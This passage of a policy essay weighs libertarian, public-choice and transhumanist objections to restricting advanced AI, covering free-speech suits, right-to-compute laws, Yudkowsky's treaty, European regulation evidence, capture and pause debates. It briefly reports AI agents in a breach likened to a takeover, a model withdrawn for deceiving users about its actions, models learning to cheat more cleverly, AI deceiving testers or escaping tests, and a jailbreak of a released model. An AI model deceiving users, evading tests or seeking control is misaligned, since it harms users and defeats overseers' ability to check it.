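In *AI + 1A*, written for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold (2026) disputes Conway's doubts. His argument starts from the listener, so it does not require the chatbot to be a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that the post office could not make an American return a postcard before it delivered his copy of a Chinese communist magazine. In 1959 the Court had refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, since he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold argues that government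 pressure on an AI company similarly restricts what its users can learn. He adds that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits, much as newspaper editors do.

This argument is strong against a law that dictates what chatbots output about politics, but much weaker against a cap on compute, which doesn't restrict what a company's model can output. In the Bernstein case, Fletcher repeated the Supreme Court's distinction between a licence to speak and an ordinary building permit. A city may require a newspaper to get a permit for its new printing works, because the rule covers builders in general and gives officials little opportunity for censorship. A compute cap falls somewhere between the two, because it would apply regardless of what a model outputs but would single out an industry whose main product is words.

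Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has made free-speech claims against two state laws. Minnesota's law forbids using AI to turn a real person's picture into a sexual image, and companies that break it risk a civil penalty of up to $500,000. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*, the judge cited the public interest, the company's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, which leaves the speech question largely open.

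The other suit matters more for frontier AI. California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the company argues that this compels it to speak and destroys its property by exposing trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the judges test the law. The company wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly fitted to it. Few disclosure laws would be safe under that test. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California asks for the most lenient one. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on 18 November. The judges cited earlier decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate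 change. They had not published a decision ten days after the hearing.

### Right-to-compute laws

Courts may not apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on AI developers, so some state legislators want to write that standard into statute. Montana did so first, with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Under the act, any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act traces this right to the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression.

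Its definitions are very broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Government actions include any "test" or "permit", so compulsory testing and licensing would both have to meet the standard. A compelling interest must be one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that milder measures cannot achieve. The act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
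- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending nuisances that data centres cause, such as noise.

The list is open, and a court could easily add the prevention of a catastrophe. The requirement that a restriction be "demonstrably necessary" is harder to meet. *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire* praises a similar bill because it "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government" and makes agencies concentrate on proven threats. Montana's act also puts the burden on the government, whereas the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle puts it on the developer. Whichever side bears the burden will usually lose, because if nobody can prove a superintelligence safe before building it, nobody can prove it deadly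 beforehand either.

The act restrains government much less than its wording suggests. It binds only state and local government, so it could not stop the federal government from banning superintelligence or joining a treaty. A later Montana legislature could repeal it. The phrase "for lawful purposes" might also let a legislature ban a kind of training and then argue that the act no longer covers it because it is unlawful. Judges would probably reject that reading because it would leave the act with no effect.

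The act's one requirement is that anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy after putting the system into service. The Mackinac Center also credits Montana with requiring a shutdown mechanism, but the legislature removed that requirement from the bill before passing it.

Morabito's employer, the American Legislative Exchange Council, offers legislators in other states a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, with nearly the same wording. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supports such bills because it thinks compliance costs can amount to a ban even when nobody intends one. Critics think the industry is protecting itself. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that the bills appeared just as some of the world's largest companies were racing to build data centres. Early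 in 2026, legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering such bills. New Hampshire's did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, and no other state seems to have followed Montana so far.

### Yudkowsky's defence of lawful force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, grew up on libertarian writing and answers the rights objection from that background. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that if you refuse to pay your taxes, then refuse to pay the fine, then try to escape from jail, someone will shoot you. Yudkowsky accepts that all law rests on force in this way, including the law he wants. He proposes a treaty to gather the specialised chips behind large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision,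 with air strikes on illegal data centres as the last resort.

But Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of force. A bandit's violence is hard to foresee and hard to escape. In a state that works well, force comes from a few known sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn, and anyone can avoid it by following those rules, for example by paying their taxes. Yudkowsky thinks most people see a moral difference here even if political philosophers do not. He adds that, for nearly everyone, an order not to smuggle chips and build a superintelligence would add very little to what they are already forbidden to do.

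Predictability is valuable, but it does not make a law just. Yudkowsky concedes that demanding two-thirds of a peasant's harvest may be terribly unjust even if the peasant can avoid violence by paying. A libertarian can add the example of a gang that controls a town, publishes its rates for protection and never touches a shopkeeper who pays. The gang is still committing extortion, even though its force is predictable, avoidable and comes from a single known source. Something else must therefore make a tax or an AI ban better than the gang's demands, perhaps its purpose or the consent of the people under it.

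Hayek faced a similar difficulty in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that general rules, known in advance and equal for all, leave people free in a way that an official's personal commands do not, because people can plan around the rules. But he admitted that such rules could still restrict liberty severely, as a clear law forbidding everyone to practise a certain religion would.

Yudkowsky's distinction does answer libertarians who mainly fear arbitrary power. Fletcher faulted the encryption rules partly because nobody could tell what officials would allow. A ban on superintelligence could have the same fault if developers could not know whether their next model would count as superintelligent. Yudkowsky wants a sharp, conservative line instead, and chips are much easier to count than intelligence is to measure. But a conservative line makes the state's force more predictable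 by also forbidding many projects that would never have hurt anyone. More harmless people would then face that force, which is what troubles someone who argues from rights.

Real states can also be less predictable than the ideal one. A reader commenting on the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. States often make exceptions to their own rules, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to "a high-functioning ideal state", so the reply does not refute him. But it does mean that his defence covers an AI treaty only as far as the governments enforcing it keep to its terms.

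His other argument is more effective because it concerns what AI does to people who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky sorts products by whom they endanger:

| Who is in danger | Who should deal with it |
|---|---|
| Only customers who know the risk | The company and the customer |
| People near the customer, as with cigarette smoke | Cities or countries, each with its own laws |
| People on the other side of the world | Governments together, by treaty |

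He puts superintelligence in the last row because a data centre in Iceland could kill people in Ohio. A law in one country would not protect its citizens, and stopping one company would only send its researchers and chips elsewhere. He concludes that the force has to apply everywhere to work. He rejects private attacks on AI companies for the same reason, since they could not stop the rest of the industry.

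This scheme keeps the libertarian rule for products that endanger only willing customers, but it challenges the rights argument's premise that training a model harms nobody. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the company is more like someone storing explosives under a block of flats than a farmer with his own tools. But a model that would never have hurt a stranger belongs in the first row of the table, so a government must judge how dangerous a model is before placing it. Libertarians who think the danger is remote can therefore accept the whole scheme and still oppose the treaty.

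The table also leaves a problem about consent unresolved. Yudkowsky tolerates different local laws partly because people who dislike one can move away. Under a worldwide ban, someone who wants to build advanced AI has nowhere to go, but neither would the rest of humanity if that person built a superintelligence and lost control of it. The freedom to leave therefore cannot settle the conflict between that person and everyone else.

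## The objection that regulators know too little and serve the wrong interests

A libertarian can accept that the state may sometimes use force to protect people from dangerous AI and still doubt that officials would use that force well. Officials may stop the wrong projects because they cannot tell which ones are dangerous, or write rules that favor the biggest companies. A pause might even make AI less safe. These objections are predictions about how officials and companies behave, unlike the claim that people have a right to train AI, so the history of other regulated industries can help test them.

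### Hayek's knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek used tin to illustrate the problem. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to another metal, though hardly any of them know about the mine. To get the same result, a planner would have to learn how badly each factory needs its tin and what it could use instead. Much of that is practical know-how that nobody at the factory has written down.

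Some knowledge about a new technology does not exist until people try it. Hayek called competition a discovery procedure. Companies offer different products, and people learn which were worth making only after customers buy some and ignore others. If a government allows a product and withdraws it after it does harm, people have at least learned something. Prior restraint prevents the trial, so a regulator who refuses a good product may never learn that it was good.

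Hayek recognised limits to this argument. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted laws against poisonous substances and pointed out that a factory's owner does not bear all the damage from its smoke. Prices reflect only the costs that somebody pays. Buyers of AI services do not pay for the risk to strangers, so the price of a model does not reflect how dangerous it is. The argument is also strongest when the relevant knowledge exists but is scattered among many people, whereas the developers of a superintelligence may know as little as the regulator.

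### Thierer's case for permissionless innovation

The best-known defender of permissionless innovation is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In May 2025 he told a US House committee that AI could be "born free" or born in a regulatory cage. He argued that Congress left the internet largely free in the 1990s, and that by 2022 the American digital economy had over $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs. In his account, Europe ruined its digital industry with too many rules.

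Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in the United States in less than five months. He asked the committee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions and requirements, which a large company could hand to its lawyers. He wanted Congress to grant AI a "learning period" by stopping most new state and local AI rules.

One of his precedents, a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, fits superintelligence badly. The law limited federal safety rules for the people on board, who must first confirm in writing that they know the risks. But it kept a prior restraint, government licensing of launches, to protect people on the ground. Most of the people a superintelligence could endanger are in the same position as those on the ground.

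Thierer also argues that existing law already covers AI harms through consumer protection and civil rights laws, product recall powers, product liability law and the common law. He cites a 2023 statement in which the heads of four federal agencies said they would apply their existing powers to automated systems. He is largely right about ordinary harms, since cheating customers with a chatbot breaks the same laws as cheating them with a salesman. But most of these laws take effect only after someone has been harmed, and victims can recover damages only if the courts are working and the defendant can pay.

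Thierer's case for a learning period also depends on the first serious error not being fatal, which advocates of precaution doubt. So far the errors have been small enough to learn from, and the Hugging Face breach did little damage while teaching developers a good deal. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, finds the breach less reassuring. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that it followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would. It differed mainly in that the AI agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If he is right, people may not get many more chances to learn from small errors.

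### What European rules have done

Thierer's claim about Europe is easier to test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

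The apps that disappeared were probably the less valuable ones, since their developers already knew how few users they had. Developers of new apps have to guess. In the researchers' model, a developer's estimate of an app's revenue equals the true revenue plus a random error, and the developer launches the app only if the estimate exceeds the cost. A law that raises the cost therefore eliminates the apps with the lowest estimates. If developers could predict success, hardly any of those apps would have become popular, but if their errors are large, many would have. The errors appear to be large, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total.

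That is good evidence for Hayek's view that nobody can pick the successes in advance. The size of the loss is less certain. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, but the figure comes from a model and leaves out the value of privacy. They also had no clear group of unaffected apps to compare against, because the law covers anyone who handles Europeans' data. Still, their survey of 650 German developers makes coincidence unlikely. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

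Investors seem to have reacted too. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors made about 80 deals a month in European ventures before the law took effect and about 50 afterward, while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reach the opposite conclusion from patents. They compared applications to the European Patent Office before and after major EU laws:

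| Growth in patent applications | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, after the GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Privacy technology, international patents only | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| AI, after the AI Act | 97.9% | 78.6% |

They treat international patents, which have applicants or inventors in several countries, as more valuable. No law led to an absolute fall in European patents, which counts against the strongest claims about Europe. But a privacy law creates demand for privacy technology, so it can lead to more patents in that field even if it puts app developers out of business. The AI figure is hardly a test because it uses a single later year, 2021, when the EU had only proposed the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024.

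Tomić and Dragičević also asked why Europe spends less on research than the United States, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each explained between 34% and 51% of the gap (the shares overlap), while regulation explained about 2%. This result casts serious doubt on Thierer's explanation for Europe's weakness. But they measured product-market regulation in general, which could hide a large effect of digital rules. Their evidence against a European brain drain is weaker. They found that European companies patent more AI inventions by people living in America than American companies patent by people living in Europe, but those living in America include Europeans who have moved there.

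Few studies examine AI rules themselves. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund study, looked at share prices when the EU proposed the AI Act. Companies with a deeper presence in Europe and faster AI hiring earned higher returns, and neither their size nor their lobbying explained the difference. Investors apparently expected experience with European rules to become an advantage over competitors. A company can therefore benefit from regulation it did not help write.

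Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of developers at small European technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. The survey does not show how many of those features were dangerous.

Regulation can also help innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which environmental rules consistently encouraged innovation. It also cites a British financial "sandbox", in which companies try out new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Participating companies became 50% more likely to raise capital. Hayek's argument hardly applies to a sandbox, because companies still get to test their products.

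### Officials' incentives in medicine and nuclear power

Public choice economists think regulators err toward excessive caution. An official who approves a drug that kills people will face hearings and headlines. If the official delays a good drug for three years, the patients who die in the meantime never learn what would have saved them, and nobody blames the agency.

American drug law is the classic case. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, with little sign that the missing drugs would have been ineffective. Later researchers pointed out that drug research also became less productive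 in Britain, which had no such rule at first, though the decline there was smaller. The law therefore probably caused much, but not all, of the American decline.

Public choice theory predicts that regulators will approve drugs too slowly, and a 1992 reform provides a test. Drug companies began to pay fees so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The agency had therefore been too slow, but Congress fixed part of the problem with more staff and kept the rule that companies must prove their drugs safe and effective.

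Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the same point about nuclear power. He says the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, because the commission stopped anyone from building plants until 2023. He exaggerates, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and dozens of plants already under construction opened in later years. But orders for new plants did stop. Americans burned coal instead, and no regulator had to answer for the people its smoke killed every year.

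Regulation was only part of the reason. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs nearly tripled between American reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, before the commission existed. In South Korea, where builders repeated a standard design, costs fell. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributed more than half of the American increase from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Changing safety rules caused some of those expenses, but so did poor management and low productivity.

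Astral Codex Ten concludes that regulation fails in a predictable way, usually preventing the bad things but also many good ones. If the worst AI can do is produce more spam, such regulation would do far more harm than good. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could welcome a regulator as obstructive as San Francisco's housing officials. The essay adds that even an overcautious regulator would fail if an AI could deceive its testers or escape from the test.

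### Where strict rules worked

Passenger aviation is very safe and operates under prior restraint, meaning that no new airliner may carry American passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* that a passenger's worldwide risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and pilot training account for much of the improvement, and investigators learned from hundreds of crashes. Aviation therefore shows that strict licensing can coexist with rapid learning, but that learning depended on accidents that did not threaten most of the world's population.

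Aviation also had one of the worst cases of regulation protecting incumbents. From 1938 to 1978 a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it let in no new major airline. Congress then abolished its control over routes and fares but kept the safety rules. The safety regulator, the FAA, has also relied on the industry it oversees. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the agency's own officials did. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

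In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarises, the policy researcher David Manheim cited another success, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, as evidence that a pause on AI could work. Governments agreed under the treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They have since eliminated nearly 99% of the substances it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits for years and supported an international one only in 1986, when it was developing substitutes. Its self-interest probably made the treaty easier to pass without making it worse for the ozone layer.

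CFCs were easy to ban because chemists could identify them exactly and industry could replace them at moderate cost. Superintelligence is harder to define, and no substitute offers all of its promised benefits. A cap on compute is closer to the CFC ban than a licensing system is, because officials would count chips instead of judging whether each model is safe. They would need less knowledge and have fewer favours to hand out. Someone who distrusts regulators for Hayek's reasons might therefore prefer a cap to licensing, even though a cap is cruder and would stop more harmless projects.

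### Dean Ball's argument for a law that binds the government

Dean Ball, who opposed the 2025 superintelligence statement, shares much of Thierer's outlook. In his March 2026 essay *2023*, he calls himself a techno-optimist and criticises people who assume that a superintelligence could do almost anything. But he had already proposed some regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such laws would not need rewriting whenever the models changed.

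Ball's essay *Leviathan Waking* describes how the American government restricted AI in June 2026 with hardly any law to guide it. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing and expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Anthropic then released Fable, a public version of its Mythos model with strict safeguards. Officials learned of a "jailbreak", a way round some of the safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When it refused, they imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The export-control order arrived on 12 June, reportedly after Amazon's chief executive told the White House that his team had found a jailbreak (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Fable models have since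 returned to the market.

In *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system in which nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get a licence, so officials would refuse every request. Yet he thought the officials were right to worry about catastrophe. Others in and around the administration had spent the previous year playing down the danger, and a draft order that leaked seven months earlier called it a "purely speculative suspicion". This counts against the theory that officials are always too cautious, because they were too relaxed until the danger became visible and then overreacted.

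Ball's diagnosis is close to Hayek's. He thinks politicians are reasonably good at deciding what is fair but bad at technical judgments, such as how serious a jailbreak is. In this case they had little time, little expertise and a grudge against the company. Thierer wants fewer AI rules, but Ball thinks the lack of a proper law left the government free to act on impulse. He wants Congress to pass a law that binds officials as well as companies, much as the FDA must give written reasons for rejecting a drug and face appeals. He says the cryptocurrency industry, including most of its hardcore libertarians, came to prefer clear regulation after a similar experience.

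Private bodies would make the technical judgments under public supervision and compete with one another, an idea Ball takes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Competition might help the rules keep up with the technology, but it might also reward the most lenient body, as happened before 2008 when banks took their mortgage securities to whichever agency would rate them highest.

Ball announced in June that he was joining OpenAI, so he now has an interest in how the government treats AI companies. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September he called for an end to the AI race and for international coordination. That position does not obviously serve OpenAI's business. He wrote that experts can no longer robustly guarantee that frontier systems will not do dangerous things, or soon won't be able to. In June he had argued that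 people can learn how to make AI safe only from real-world use. If both claims are true, developers need trial and error to make AI safe, but it may not be enough.

### Capture in AI policy

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion about AI companies in September 2026, when he called their requests for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

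Anthropic is the most obvious company to suspect of seeking regulation that serves its own interests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would make companies assess risks before each new training run and let a regulator block dangerous models. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. A company with that much money can easily afford auditors that a smaller rival might not be able to.

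But the bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was milder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

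A company that wanted to shut out competitors would be unlikely to choose a law that almost never blocks a model. The draft better fits a company that accepts regulation in public and softens it in private. A more innocent explanation is that the government had disabled Anthropic's best models four months earlier, which gave the company good reason to want a judge involved. The draft alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

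Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. If lawmakers later make its standards compulsory, three companies will have written the rules for all their competitors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, carries less of that risk because its full licensing scheme covers only companies with very large revenues and AI spending, Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2*, though critics worry that a regulator could move the thresholds.

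Much of the industry's political spending has gone into preventing regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up similar funds. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* expressed doubt that such spending would achieve much, because there was little evidence that the cryptocurrency industry's fund had swung elections. After the November 2026 midterms Transformer reported that the AI industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

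The theory that big companies always want regulation cannot explain this spending. Public choice economists can reply that each company backs the rules that hurt its rivals most and fights the rest. That is plausible, but it means a company's support for a law is weak evidence of capture. To show capture, critics have to identify which provisions would keep competitors out.

### Whether a pause would backfire

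AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten summarizes her argument and the replies to it. She reasoned that safety researchers learn by experimenting on capable models, and that a pause would limit them to GPT-4 or weaker. She thought that work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends.

Chips would also keep improving during the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten. When the pause ended, companies could use all the extra power at once, and AI would improve in a jump instead of in steps that people could test. A gradual end would make the jump smaller, but Belrose expected political pressure to end the pause quickly.

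She also expected that researchers who cared little about safety would join companies in countries without a pause, or work for them remotely, and that illegal labs would rent chips abroad. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between legal systems, models this kind of response. In its model, a government regulates, and companies comply or move their activities elsewhere. If they move, the government must tolerate the evasion or extend its rules across borders.

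No government has imposed the pause that Belrose argued against, so nobody can yet say whether it would have led to illegal labs or a sudden jump in capabilities. Later evidence counts against her optimism about safety research, which she based on developers' success in making language models behave. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users about its actions more than the previous model had. Christiano says that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. But researchers discovered these problems in models far more capable than GPT-4, which supports Belrose's claim that safety research needs strong models.

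She also predicted that a pause would become part of a culture war, but AI policy became one even though there was no pause. President Trump has spoken of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and Ball complained in September that the debate had grown more tribal and cruel.

Belrose feared that a pause would hold back safety research, and voluntary slowdowns at some companies offer a small test of that argument. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it improved its monitoring. As the headline suggests, Meta did not wait. Anthropic has postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and UA.News reports that it moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work. These delays came with more safety work,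 but the companies still had their most advanced models to experiment on, and a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence about the effects of a legal pause lasting years.

The competitor's behaviour fits Belrose's warning about places with laxer rules, but supporters of restriction draw the opposite lesson from it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on AI capability that no developer would cross until researchers can understand and monitor models better, according to *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* in The Straits Times. Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. If Belrose is right that the work would move abroad, a law would not be enough without a treaty like the one Yudkowsky wants.

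## The transhumanist objection

Transhumanists could object even to a pause run by honest and competent officials. They expect advanced AI to cure diseases, reverse ageing and let people redesign their own minds, and a pause would delay these benefits. Some also think that AI systems would be valuable for their own sake, as humanity's descendants.

### The proactionary principle

At the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, participants criticised the precautionary principle, and Max More wrote up an alternative. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Ronald Bailey, who later answered the 2023 pause letter in Reason. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, makes seven demands of anyone who considers restricting a technology:

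1. The freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so whoever proposes a restriction has to prove the case for it.
2. Judge risks by the available science and not by popular perception, and allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and count the technology's benefits in full.
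5. Estimate what people lose by giving up the technology, and what the alternatives would cost and risk.
6. Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. Where the activity also has benefits, discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Keep any restriction in proportion.
7. When choosing among restrictions, put human and other intelligent life before other species, and human health before the environment. Give priority to threats that are immediate, more certain or irreversible, and prefer the measure with the highest expected value.

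More's main complaint is that people who invoke precaution imagine the worst about a new technology and assume that nothing terrible will happen without it, although infection, famine and ageing kill people whether or not anyone innovates. He cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all the dangerous chemicals people encounter are natural, while the public mostly fears synthetic ones. More adds that restrictions do harm by slowing economic growth, because people in poorer countries have worse health. He prefers the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk, and he compares a precautionary ban to an injunction that no court has examined.

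He claims that if earlier generations had widely applied the precautionary principle, people would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. X-rays are a good example of the learning he wants to protect. Early operators suffered burns and cancers, and later ones learned to use shielding and smaller doses, but people might not get the chance to learn from early mistakes with superintelligence.

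More's charges against the precautionary principle do not fit every version of it, though he calls every version inadequate. The Rio Declaration, which he quotes, calls only for cost-effective measures, so anyone who follows it has to consider what a restriction costs. His own principle also became more even-handed. More (2006) described it as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". His new summary no longer mentioned the burden of proof, and it gave responsibilities both to those who develop a technology and to those who restrict it.

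### Applying the principle to a pause

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would lift its pause once a new federal regulator had rules in place. A legislator who followed More's original text would first ask Sanders and Casar for evidence, and public fear would not count. More's principle therefore conflicts with the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which would keep a prohibition in force until the public supported lifting it. Expert surveys would carry a little more weight than public fear, though they collect opinions rather than measurements. Tests and incidents such as the Hugging Face breach would probably count most.

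The legislator would then list the harms the pause might cause. More's rule about dealing with proven threats first counts heavily against the pause, because cancer and heart disease will certainly kill people during it, while no AI takeover has ever killed anyone. So does Belrose's warning that researchers would move to countries with laxer rules.

Other parts of the principle support the pause. More gives less weight to harms that people can adapt to, but this discount doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody can adapt to it. He also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. The legislator would have to weigh a proven danger against an irreversible one, and More's general advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

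Whether a pause in AI development would save more lives than it would lose depends on how much it reduced the risk from AI and how long it delayed medical progress. With about 8 billion people alive, a pause that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, more than the number of people who die of all causes in a year. If it lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it would save 800,000, and even a short delay to medical progress might lead to more deaths than that. Nick Bostrom makes this kind of comparison in detail in his 2026 model of when to build superintelligence.

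Someone can thus accept the proactionary principle and still support a pause if they think the danger is large and the pause would reduce it. The principle matters most when nobody can estimate the danger. In that case, research may continue under More's original text but must stop under the Wingspread version of precaution.

His demand for proportion also makes the pause easier to defend than the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, which would continue even if researchers learned to build it safely. But the pause has no fixed end date, so it too could last indefinitely if Congress never funded the regulator.

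### David Wood's reply to More

More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. David Wood, a British futurist who shares More's hopes for the technology, replied in *The rise of AI* (2023). He complained that More seemed to leave only two choices, stopping AI out of fear or hurrying to get its benefits. Wood said that a traveller who sees a beautiful valley across a dangerous river can also look for a good place to build a bridge.

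More answered in the comments that he had never advocated hurrying without safety measures. His essay recommended several steps that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, including holding its creators and users liable for harm. He opposed a central department of AI.

They also disagreed about how to calculate the risk. More borrowed the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. Among other things, the AI must be able to act in the world, escape control, improve itself and deceive people. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all eight is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Wood replied that there are many separate routes to catastrophe. Someone might hack an AI, for example, or several AIs might interact in ways nobody foresaw. With five independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of a catastrophe is almost 10%.

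More conceded that Wood's method makes sense for the whole range of AI risks. He said he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities and had ended up presenting his own list as obstacles to one scenario, in which an AI kills everyone. Even for that scenario, multiplying can badly understate the risk, because the conditions are not independent. An AI intelligent enough to improve itself is also more likely to be good at deception and hard to control.

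Finally, Wood argued that people should be free to make mistakes that cause only local harm, since they learn from them, but not mistakes that could ruin everyone, and that regulation can make this distinction. More, who by this stage disagreed with Wood more about regulators than about AI, did not dispute the distinction but doubted that a real agency would respect it. He cited American nuclear regulation and the work of Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice theory.

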